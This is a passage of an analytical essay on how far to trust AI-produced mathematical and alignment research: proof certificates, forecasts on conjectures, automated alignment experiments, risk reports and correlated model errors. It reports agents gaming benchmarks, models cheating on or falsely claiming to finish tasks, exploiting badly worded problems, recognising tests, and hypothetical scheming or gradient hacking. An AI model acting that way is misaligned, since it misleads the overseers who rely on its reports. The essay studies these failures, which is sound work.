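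Back-translation can catch such mistakes. One language model translates the formal statement into ordinary language without seeing the original theorem, or with instructions to keep any errors it notices. A second model, or a person, then compares the translation with the original. A literal translation of the Goldbach example begins "for every even prime number greater than 2", where the extra word "prime" is much easier to spot than a stray condition in code. The method depends on a literal translation, because a model that recognised the famous conjecture and wrote out the usual version would hide the error.

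### One hundred conjectures

Khaitan and colleagues used both formal proofs and back-translation in their study of forecasts on open conjectures. The first section gives the study's results by confidence band. On 12 August 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 problems in geometric analysis, half little known and half moderately well known. It then worked on all of them until 1 September, using web searches, computation and parallel copies of itself.

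The researchers excluded 13 problems. Eight had already been solved when the model gave its forecasts, two by the model while it was compiling the list and six by other people. The list had wrongly described five of these eight as open. Another three turned out not to pose clear true-or-false questions, and the last two had gaps in their wording that the model exploited.

On the remaining 87 problems, the average stated probability was 0.617, and the model solved nine (10.3%). The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% for every problem would have scored. A forecast of 10% for every problem would have scored about 0.09, although nobody knew that rate beforehand.

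The AUROC of 0.714 is weaker evidence of discrimination than it seems. One argument settled two of the nine problems and related work settled another three, so the successes come from six groups of problems. When Khaitan and colleagues allowed for such links, on a slightly larger set of 92 problems, the 95% interval ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes 0.5, the value expected from guessing. They also don't report how much effort the model spent on each problem. If it worked longer on those it rated highly, the forecasts were partly self-fulfilling. The model listed only problems it rated at 0.5 or more, so the study provides no evidence about lower forecasts.

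The probabilities were forecasts made before the attempts. The researchers relied on Lean to judge the finished proofs, and it accepted all of them, including the two answers to badly worded questions. One of those questions concerned an equation containing a quantity raised to the power *a*. The conjecture was that every suitable solution is a quadratic function, for all *a* outside a certain range. The model chose *a* = 0. Any positive quantity to the power 0 equals 1, which reduces the equation to 0 = 0, so every function solves it, including ones that aren't quadratic.

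The other question was about surfaces that can have several overlapping layers. The original conjecture required each layer to count a whole number of times, but the written question omitted this requirement. The model built a counterexample from parallel planes with fractional weights.

Back-translation, in which one model turns each Lean statement into literal English and another compares the English with the written problem, did not prevent either failure. All 13 statements the models examined passed. They had caught mistakes in earlier drafts, including a missing scale factor that would have made a hypothesis impossible to satisfy. But comparing a statement with the written problem can't detect a condition missing from the problem. The researchers give no error rate for the method, and 13 passes are too few to estimate one.

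The nine genuine solutions had a different weakness. Mathlib lacks much of the theory that geometric analysis uses, so each of the nine certificates takes some geometric facts as hypotheses or builds them into its definitions. These assumptions don't appear in the list of axioms, which shows only the three standard ones for all nine. A reader has to examine the theorem's statement to find them. The two failed answers addressed the wrong questions, but their certificates assume nothing extra, so they look more secure than the nine solutions if judged by the certificates alone.

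### Proofs in ordinary language

Most mathematicians still write proofs in ordinary language, and so do most language models. Experts have to judge these proofs, which limits how many can be checked. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) had Google DeepMind's AI agent Aletheia attempt 700 problems that a website devoted to Erdős listed as open. Aletheia writes a proof and then checks it, also in ordinary language. Mathematicians examined only the answers that passed this check.

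| Stage | Problems left |
|---|---|
| Listed as open in December 2025 | 700 |
| Passed Aletheia's own check | 212 |
| Passed a quick review by mathematicians | 27 |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new, in whole or in part | 4 |

The 212 answers also test Aletheia as a proof grader. Leaving out 12 that the mathematicians could not classify, 137 of 200 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed, so an answer that passed the check had a 31.5% chance of being right. Nobody graded the answers to the other 488 problems, so the test doesn't show how well Aletheia separates right answers from wrong ones. At best, if none of those answers was right, the check raised the share of correct answers from about 9% to 31.5%, but if they were right as often as the others, it didn't raise the share at all.

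More recent evidence is encouraging but limited. Khaitan and colleagues had a separate copy of the model check each answer. It accepted 11 answers to problems that were open at the start, and all 11 later passed in Lean, given their assumed hypotheses. If these were a random sample, the true pass rate for accepted answers would probably be above 74%. But the problems and models differed from those in the Erdős study, and writing the Lean version gave the model a chance to repair small mistakes. Neither study shows how often a checker rejects a good proof.

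Human graders don't always agree either. Four of five mathematicians accepted Aletheia's first answer to one problem, but the fifth rejected it because it called an important step "standard" without giving the details. They still disagreed after arguing about it. A score for proofs in ordinary language can't be more exact than the judgements used to test it, whereas a proof in Lean would have had to include the missing details.

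Interpreting the problems was a bigger obstacle than answering them correctly. Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 did not address what Erdős meant. Feng and colleagues had not given Aletheia the website's definitions, so it often chose the wrong meaning of an ambiguous term. Sometimes the website had copied a problem wrongly. In one case it had copied Erdős accurately, but he had misstated the problem, and only outside experts noticed.

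The slowest step was finding out whether a solution was new. At one point the team counted nine new solutions, and it later removed some only because of problems with the literature or with what the question meant. One of the problems had been answered in passing in a 1981 paper whose authors apparently didn't know it was an Erdős problem. Aletheia could also have learned an old idea in training and reproduced it without credit. The experts thought none of the four remaining solutions was enough for a research paper.

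Checking a proof formally does not establish that the result is new. GPT-5.2 Pro solved Erdős problem 397, and a second AI system formalized the proof in Lean. The proof was valid, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that the problem had appeared on a 2012 test for choosing China's olympiad team, so a solution was already known.

People still have to assess novelty and importance by other means. Anthropic reports that when Claude found a new result in number theory, it downloaded 54 papers to look for earlier versions and recommended that a human number theorist check the findings. Two of the company's mathematicians then studied how the result related to previous work, while another employee worked with Claude on a Lean version. Some valuable results don't count as answers under a strict formal test. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of conjectures about number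 sequences, accepts only a proof or disproof of a conjecture. Mathematicians would often be just as satisfied to learn that a conjecture implies a famous unsolved problem, since this explains why nobody has proved it.

### What a certificate leaves to estimate

If someone had tried to translate all 200 graded Erdős answers into Lean, stating each problem as Aletheia understood it and leaving flawed proofs unrepaired, 63 would have passed.

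| | All 200 answers | The 63 that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Valid proof | 31.5% | 100% |
| Answers the intended question | 6.5% | 20.6% |
| Also apparently new | 2.0% | 6.3% |

Certificates would triple the share of useful answers, but almost four out of five would still answer the wrong question. A reader who needed a 95% chance that a result answers the intended question would have to read each result's statement before relying on it.

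A certificate can replace a score when people agree on the formal statement before anyone writes the proof. The clearest case is Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement takes one line. Anthropic used comparator to confirm that the theorem matches the version already in Mathlib, so someone who understands that line doesn't need to read the other 13 million lines. The intermediate results are narrower than their names suggest, and the project's documentation warns against citing its versions of Mazur's or Ribet's theorems as the general ones, but this doesn't weaken the final statement.

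The classification of finite simple groups takes more reading. Its list includes sixteen infinite families of one kind and 26 exceptional groups, each of which needs a definition. If one of those definitions admitted too many groups, the formal theorem would be weaker than the real one. Checking the definitions is still far less work than checking 43.1 million lines.

When every paper has its own theorem, somebody has to examine each statement. According to the Xena blog, about 325 of OpenAI's 722 papers include Lean code. The blog recommends several tests for AI-generated code, but nobody had yet applied them systematically to these papers. A confidence score for faithfulness could help people choose which statements to read first. Experts could calibrate the score by reading a random sample of formal statements and comparing their judgements with the results of back-translation. This would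 be feasible because statements are usually much shorter than proofs. For some purposes, a few unfaithful statements are tolerable. *OEIS Open* acknowledges that some of its conjectures may be wrongly formalized but still considers the benchmark useful for comparing models, since they are all tested on the same statements.

When a certificate includes added hypotheses, someone must judge each one separately. If a hypothesis is a well-known theorem that Mathlib lacks, the risk is probably small. Axiom's 34 noteworthy deviations amount to about one per 440 pages of the original proof, and none made the classification false. But a hypothesis can also contain the whole difficulty of the problem. Khaitan and colleagues' model gave itself an 85% chance of settling a conjecture about a curved surface called the critical hyperbolic catenoid. It showed that the conjecture depends only on the signs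 of two explicit quantities, and Lean accepted the argument. Nobody has proved what the signs are, so the researchers counted the conjecture as open.

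## Can automated alignment research be given comparable scores?

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and how to find out whether they do. Much of it is experimental. A researcher who suspects that a model flatters its users might write a test for flattery, change the model's training and run the test again. AI agents can now carry out this whole cycle. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) also cites work in which agents build test environments and monitor other models for bad behaviour. In the early stage of automation the paper describes, people still choose the targets and decide what the results imply about a model's safety.

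Developers may rely on results from automated alignment research when deciding whether to deploy a powerful model, so they need to know which results to believe. Two experiments from Anthropic's fellowship programme in 2026 produced a number for every method the AI agents tried. They also tested whether the best methods worked in other settings, which gives some indication of how far the numbers could be trusted.

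### A near-perfect result that only partly transferred

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes agents working on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with feedback from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for a future AI system that is more capable than they are. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

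$$\text{PGR} = \frac{s-w}{c-w}$$

Here *w* is the weak teacher's performance, and *s* and *c* are the strong model's performance after training on the teacher's answers and on correct answers, respectively. If the teacher gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model gets 75% right after training on the teacher's answers and 80% after training on correct answers, the PGR is 0.75.

Anthropic gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a workspace each, a shared forum and a server that returned the PGR of any method they submitted. Each copy got a different, deliberately vague starting point, because copies without one quickly settled on similar ideas. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods on a set of chat tasks and reached a PGR of 0.23. The copies reached 0.97 after five more days, or 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

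Anthropic then applied the agents' two best methods to tasks they had not seen. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human baseline. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it produced no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic cautions that this trial covered a single method and used simple scoring.

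A PGR of 0.97 measures how well a method worked for one pair of models on one kind of task. Anyone who wants to use the method elsewhere needs to know how likely it is to work there, and Anthropic reports no estimate of that. The chat results would have been a poor basis for one, since the two top methods had opposite effects on coding. Anthropic attributes this to the agents' tendency to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with.

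Some of the agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the strong model choose that answer. Another ran the code it was supposed to judge and read the result. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries, but a method that works on only one dataset breaks no rule and is harder to spot.

### Ten failures, with several tests for each

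*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, uses a design with more protection against this. For each of ten alignment failures, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to train a small open model. Each attempt was given about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program then tested the trained model on three to five benchmarks.

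On each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved. A model that goes from 40% to 70% has closed half of the gap to 100%. The program combined these scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so a method couldn't win by doing very well on one benchmark without improving on the others. The table gives the best result Chen and colleagues report for each failure.

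| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
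| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The tests for concealing uncertainty check, among other things, whether the percentages a model states are calibrated. Agents can therefore already do useful research on confidence scores, at least for questions with known answers.

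For each failure, Chen and colleagues hid one more benchmark from the agents. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. Gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. If these ten failures were a random sample of similar ones, the chance that a top method transfers at all would probably be above 70%. This is useful evidence about the top methods as a group, although beating an untrained model is a low bar. The percentages in the table are probably somewhat too high, because each is the best of typically about 150 noisy results.

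For a final test, Chen and colleagues used Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in another. A judge model rates the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 (safest) to 10. For two failures, they audited methods from different positions on the agents' leaderboard to check whether a higher benchmark score meant a safer model.

| Position by benchmark score | Audit score, deception | Audit score, prompt injection |
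|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The benchmark score separated poor methods from average ones well, but it barely separated average methods from the best, which are the ones people would want to use. With only four methods per failure, Chen and colleagues couldn't tell whether the benefit of a higher score levels off or keeps growing, but too slowly to detect. A method at the bottom of the deception leaderboard had a slightly positive benchmark score, but the model did worse in the audit with that method than with no training.

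Whether a method worked on new benchmarks depended more on how many benchmarks it was developed on than on the size of its gain. When a team of agents worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap there. On two unseen benchmarks, the figures were −12% and 2%. Three larger teams each worked on one jailbreak benchmark, and their winning methods left the average score on the other benchmarks almost unchanged. The best sycophancy method closed only 26% of the gap across three benchmarks combined, but its improvement carried over to the hidden benchmark. A reader who knows only the percentage could therefore easily trust the wrong method.

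Chen and colleagues came close to collecting proper confidence scores. Each agent had to write a short paper describing its method before training. The system froze the paper so that the agent couldn't revise its reasoning after seeing the results, but it didn't require a forecast. If each agent had also stated the probability that its method would improve the score on the hidden benchmark, and the evaluator had run that benchmark on every method, the experiment would have produced up to 1,601 forecasts with known outcomes.

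An improvement on a benchmark may matter less if the method also weakens other abilities in ways the evaluation misses. The evaluator rejected methods that significantly reduced general ability, but with only 200 test items for instruction following, it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of these drops could be noise, but a drop in all ten looks more like a real loss of ability, although the results aren't independent because the tests all used the same prompts. Chen and colleagues describe the check as ruling out a collapse in ability, not as showing that ability was unchanged.

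Their monitor for cheating flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%). In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted the same model hoping for a higher score by chance. In others, it had copied a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the 39 became a reported result. Estimating how often agents cheat would also require knowing how many cases the monitor missed.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

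Both experiments gave agents crisp tasks, which have clear success criteria that experts agree on. Proving a theorem and raising a benchmark score are crisp tasks. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and competent experts may disagree about the result. Some are still easy to judge. People reliably recognise a picture of a bus, though hardly anyone can define exactly what makes it one. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research is full of fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. One example is deciding what an honesty test implies about a model's behaviour after deployment.

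AlphaFold's scores work best with plentiful ground truth, an exact measure of error, new cases that resemble old ones, a score that nobody optimises, and a steady supply of fresh outcomes. Crisp alignment tasks nearly meet the first condition. Training all 1,601 methods would take about 800 hours on a single graphics processor, whereas the Protein Data Bank took decades of laboratory work. But this ground truth shows only whether a benchmark score improved. Whether a powerful model would cause serious harm if it had the chance is a fuzzy question. Researchers can't safely give the model that chance, so they study substitutes such as behavioural tests, the model's internal activations, or weaker models.

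Some alignment research is also easier to measure consistently than the rest. People who run the same benchmark on the same model should get nearly the same result, apart from random variation and any errors by a judge model. But experts may reach opposite conclusions about the same alignment paper, and Carlsmith notes that researchers disagree about which existing alignment work is good. Such disagreement limits how exact a score can be, as it does for proofs in ordinary language.

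New cases will resemble old ones less over time, because the research is meant to make the next, more capable model safe. The failure to improve Claude Sonnet 4 shows that even a clear result may not hold for a different model. Bowkis and colleagues point out that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, since the models often state their intentions in their reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. Tests that depend on such signs may stop working when models no longer show them. Nobody knows how common dangerous misalignment will be among future models, so researchers also can't correct a score for the base rate, as biologists can when they search for interacting proteins.

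These agents work to raise a score, and hidden benchmarks and audits protect against this only while nobody optimises them too. In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the model reached 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. The agent was optimising the Petri score itself, so the 65% is weaker evidence than the audits in the main experiment. On fuzzy tasks, training usually optimises human approval, which leaves human reviewers without an independent check.

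On crisp tasks, researchers can easily get new outcomes to check scores against, as long as they keep writing benchmarks to replace the ones models outgrow. On the most important fuzzy questions, it could take a disaster to show that a score was overconfident.

### Errors that reviewers miss

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute conclude that AI-written alignment research will contain systematic errors that reviewers fail to notice. Part of their argument also applies to human researchers, who make mistakes on fuzzy tasks. They give four reasons why mistakes in individual AI outputs could be harder to find.

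Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the others. If reviewers caught 90% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones, for example, training would leave most of the subtle errors in place.

| | Before training on approval | After |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 80 | 10 |
| Subtle errors | 20 | 20 |
| Errors caught | 76 | 13 |
| Errors missed | 24 | 17 |

The research has improved, since fewer errors get through. But reviewers who had measured their catch rate at 76% before the change would find 13 errors afterwards and estimate that about four remain, when 17 actually remain. Their estimate would be wrong even if training had created no new errors, and worse if it had also taught the agent to make its mistakes more convincing.

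Agents can also make mistakes that would not occur to a person. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that tests whether a model is scheming (secretly pursuing a goal) and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model under test could read the name and behave well. This mistake is easy to fix once someone notices it, but reviewers tend to look for the kinds of mistakes their colleagues make. A model might also recognise another model's writing style, which a human reviewer would probably not think to check.

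Agents can also produce far more work than people, so the total number of errors rises, and reviewers may feel pressure to read faster. Eventually, some research may rest on concepts or patterns that people can't follow at all. A reviewer's approval of that research would be weak evidence that its argument is right.

Current models make serious errors. Bowkis and colleagues cite results in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task in 29% of attempts. They acknowledge that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. They predict that future errors will be harder to catch, but they don't measure how many errors reviewers miss in AI-written alignment research. The experiments by Anthropic's fellows don't settle this question, because the researchers used a benchmark to determine which methods had worked. They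 relied on their own judgement earlier, when they chose the benchmarks and inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each.

Other sciences have recovered from bad judgement through repeated testing. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether. Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory led them to abandon the idea, and the mistake did no lasting harm. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on this, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead people to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. This argument is strongest for the final decision about whether to deploy a very capable model. Many smaller mistakes, such as expecting a training method to transfer when it doesn't, can be discovered as safely as mistakes in any other field.

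### Judging the process as well as the output

Carlsmith is more optimistic, partly because people rarely judge work by its content alone. Someone checking whether a string theory textbook is accurate can read it, but also consider the professors who wrote it and the reviews it went through. The two kinds of evidence can make up for each other's weaknesses. A manager who can find careless bugs but not deliberately hidden ones can still trust an employee's code, given good evidence that the employee isn't hiding any.

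Carlsmith proposes studying how AI agents' behaviour changes as tasks get harder. If people can grade physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not level 3, they can train an agent on level 1 and see how well it does on level 2. The result is evidence about how an agent trained on level 2 would do on level 3. Researchers could test confidence scores the same way, by fitting them on easy tasks and measuring how much their calibration deteriorates on harder ones.

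The calibration error of Damani and colleagues' model rose from 0.03 to about 0.2 on new kinds of question. If a score of 95% were too high by that much, outputs with that score would be right 75% of the time. Developers who measured such a gap between levels 1 and 2 could allow for it at level 3, but only if the step from level 2 to level 3 resembled the one before. Moving from a crisp task to a fuzzy one changes the kind of task as well as its difficulty. Bowkis and colleagues object that there is no direct way to measure whether an ability has carried over to a task that nobody can grade.

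Carlsmith suggests finding fuzzy tasks that somebody can grade. Developers could withhold recent results in string theory from an agent's training, then see whether physicists from other specialities could use the agent to reproduce them. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether AI help improves their judgement. Bowkis and colleagues recommend similar experiments on tasks that are easy for experts to judge but hard for everyone else. Such experiments would measure error rates for AI-assisted review, which are a large part of the information needed for a confidence score.

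The two sides therefore agree on much of what to do next. They differ more on how far the results would extend. Carlsmith only wants agents that match the best human researchers, whose work people can already evaluate to some extent, whereas Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with a process that continues to much more capable systems. Carlsmith also expects experimental alignment research to be about as easy to evaluate as biology or physics, with the advantages of complete access to the models and experiments that run at computer speed. Agents could then do much of this research to improve methods for judging the rest.

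This is a reasonable plan, but Carlsmith concedes several limits. A large team of ordinary crowd workers probably couldn't evaluate new work in string theory, even if AI systems broke it into small parts and debated each one. Humans also have a weak record of judging conceptual research, and any argument that a model is safe is partly conceptual because someone has to interpret the experiments. Relying on evidence about the process also means assuming that agents aren't deliberately misreporting their work, since a dishonest agent could misreport only the tasks it expected no one to check.

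### Learning from questions that have answers

*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (Clymer, 2025) argues that agents could learn to seek the truth on questions people can grade, then keep doing so on questions people can't. Graders would reward agents for updating sensibly on evidence and identifying important uncertainties. To keep agents from simply agreeing with the graders, developers would choose questions on which the graders have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment. Several agents trained under slightly different conditions would then research and debate an important question, such as whether to deploy a model, and give a joint answer.

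Clymer proposes testing whether this would work. Developers could withhold all training data from after 2020 and check whether the agents forecast later events better than people do, and whether they rediscover important results, including alignment research from 2020 to 2025. This test would have real ground truth, but mostly for results that people could eventually recognise as important, so success would be weaker evidence about research that nobody can recognise as right or wrong. A commenter on Clymer's post warns that an agent might be able to tell original research from work that people already know how to evaluate. Preventing this could require withholding so much knowledge that the agent became less useful.

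The argument also sets a lower standard than a confidence score does. Clymer wants agents that reach better conclusions than people would, on the condition that the agents are, and remain, roughly as earnest as human researchers. If people's conclusions are right 60% of the time and the agents' are right 75% of the time, that justifies listening to the agents over people, but someone who needs 95% accuracy before deploying a model shouldn't act on either group's conclusions.

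Bowkis and colleagues doubt that training on a wider range of checkable tasks will be enough. Models already do well on some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, but people can judge writing fairly reliably, so they can train models on it directly. Models' success at writing is therefore poor evidence that their skills will generalize to tasks where human feedback is misleading.

A more direct way to get scores is to train agents on questions whose answers will later be known. Bowkis and colleagues discuss training a model to predict the results of alignment experiments, hoping this will help it predict whether a model would scheme after deployment. Each experiment would produce a forecast and an outcome, and the Brier penalty could reward honest probabilities. This would not require agreement on what good research looks like, and the results of experiments not yet run could not be in the training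 data. AI systems' recent success at forecasting world events suggests that they could learn to do this well, although Khaitan and colleagues' conjectures show that forecasts about research can also be far too confident.

For precise claims that experiments can test, confidence scores could work much as AlphaFold's do. An agent could state the probability that a training method will improve a hidden benchmark, that a result will replicate on a larger model, or that an effect will persist when the prompt changes. Developers would accept the high-scoring claims and use their computing time to test the rest. They would need to recalibrate the scores regularly as models changed, but each new round of experiments would supply the outcomes needed to do so.

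An agent can forecast an experiment's result perfectly and still leave the fuzzy question unanswered. Suppose half of a group of models are honest, all the honest ones pass an honesty test, and 60% of the dishonest ones pass too. An agent that gives each model an 80% chance of passing is perfectly calibrated, since 80% do pass, but only 62.5% of the models that pass are honest. To calculate that second figure, researchers would need to know how many models are honest and how often dishonest ones pass. They could estimate the pass rate of dishonest models by deliberately training some, but models that became dishonest by accident might behave differently. Bowkis and colleagues write that training on predicted results can be no better than the tests whose results the agent predicts.

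### Confidence in a rating of "low" risk

AI companies already have to reach conclusions of this kind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August 2026, bases its assessment of misalignment on eight main claims. Three describe a risk or an expected harm as low, and four are worded as likelihoods. One of those four is that severe, undetected misalignment across many situations is "very unlikely". A supporting claim about the models' training is only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the overall misalignment rating rose from "very low" in the previous report to "low". These words express degrees of confidence, but testing their calibration would require knowing what frequencies they stand for and having a set of similar cases with known outcomes.

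In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an outside assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had convinced them. They considered the report's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they were unsure whether its methods would have revealed a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

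Two assessors who agree on "low" can therefore have very different expectations for the next model. A rating based mainly on limited capabilities becomes less reliable with each more capable model, even if nothing else changes. Good safeguards might protect for longer.

The doubt about detecting a higher risk concerns discrimination, or how well the report distinguishes high risk from low. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that the risk is low, and a report of this kind would conclude "low" 95% of the time when that is true. If it would also conclude "low" 60% of the time when the risk was high, that conclusion should raise the reader's confidence only to about 86%. If it would do so just 5% of the time, confidence should rise to about 99%. METR's review gives reason to doubt that a conclusion of "low" is strong evidence here.

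Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the conclusions did not change before publication.

METR had much more access for another assessment, on whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The additional evidence did not give a clear answer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that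 researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors, so outside readers can't judge those interpretations.

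## What happens when many scored results are combined into one conclusion?

An overall safety assessment uses many pieces of research to estimate the probability that a new AI system is safe in a stated sense. For Bowkis and colleagues, "safe" means that the next generation of an AI agent is not scheming. The assessment might be a formal argument, a risk report or one expert's judgement. Whoever writes it has to combine the results, and can get this badly wrong even if every result has a good confidence score.

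Calibration compares scores with how often results are right, but doesn't measure whether errors occur together. Suppose a laboratory produces ten results about each new model and scores each result 90%. The scores are calibrated if one result in ten is wrong for every model, but also if all ten results are right for nine models out of ten and all are wrong for the tenth. In the second case, ten results that agree are no more reliable than one.

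### Ten studies that agree

Suppose ten studies each favour the conclusion that a system is safe. Each would do so with probability 0.8 if the system is safe and 0.4 if it isn't, so each result doubles the odds of safety. If the studies are independent, the ten results together multiply the odds by

$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.4}\right)^{10} = 2^{10} = 1{,}024$$

Someone who started with even odds would now put the probability that the system is unsafe at about 0.1%.

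Now suppose that all ten studies rest on one assumption, such as that the system can't recognise a test, and that this assumption has a 20% chance of being false. If it is false, each study favours safety with probability 0.8 whether the system is safe or not. A safe system still produces ten favourable results with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 0.107. For an unsafe system, the probability is

$$0.8 \times 0.4^{10} + 0.2 \times 0.8^{10} = 0.0001 + 0.0215 = 0.0216$$

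The ten results therefore multiply the odds of safety by 0.107/0.0216, or about 5. Starting from even odds, the probability that the system is unsafe is about 17%, roughly 170 times the first estimate.

The first calculation ignored the assumption when it scored each study, which explains part of the difference, but correcting the individual scores doesn't solve the problem. If we allow for the assumption, the probability that one study favours an unsafe system is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.48. A single favourable result multiplies the odds of safety by 0.8/0.48, or 1.67, which gives a calibrated probability of safety of 62.5% after one study. Multiplying ten of these corrected factors gives 165, which puts the probability that the system is unsafe at 0.6%. That combined estimate is still too low by a factor of 28, even though every individual score is now correct.

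Further studies of the same kind barely help. After *n* favourable studies, the odds have grown by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5^n}$$

which never exceeds 5. One more favourable study of the same strength that doesn't rest on the assumption would reduce the risk from 17% to 9%. So would research that cut the chance of the assumption being false from 20% to 10%.

### Where shared errors come from

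Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example, in which ten papers assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. They identify three sources of shared error. Agents with the same weights, training data and reward model tend to have the same blind spots. Human reviewers share biases. Research projects also share methods, assumptions and concepts, whoever carries them out.

Teams of AI researchers can combine several of these. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 share a forum, a leaderboard, and a survey of earlier research that four other agents compiled. This is an efficient way to find a method that works, but if the survey omits an important objection, all five agents may miss it.

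Some shared errors are easy to anticipate, as when two papers use the same technique for reading a model's internal activations. Others don't show up even in a careful comparison of every pair of studies. Suppose three studies each have a 10% chance of being wrong, and each pair has a 1% chance of both being wrong, as it would if their errors were independent. The chance that all three are wrong could still be 1%, ten times the 0.1% expected if all three were independent.

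The correlation between errors can also change suddenly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a new model that learns gradient hacking, or manipulating its own training. All the papers that had ruled this out would then be wrong at the same time, even if their errors had been unrelated for every earlier model.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report combines four arguments to conclude that severe, undetected misalignment across many situations is "very unlikely". They concern experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, the training of the current models, and tests of the current models' alignment. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Concluding "very unlikely" from all four is reasonable if they would fail for different reasons. But the report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. That would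 weaken the argument from alignment tests, and also the argument from earlier models if those models had recognised their tests.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed on errors somewhat more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, in a study of 130 models that adjusted for the agreement that high accuracy produces by itself.

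A common way to express the loss is the effective number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Here *n* is the number of models and *ρ* is the average correlation between the errors of two models. The correlation is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always err on the same items. With a correlation of 0.5, three models count as 1.5 independent votes, and no number of models counts as more than two.

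Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Together, the models were worth 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models were worth about 1.6 votes, and in *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), trading recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek were worth 1.03 votes.

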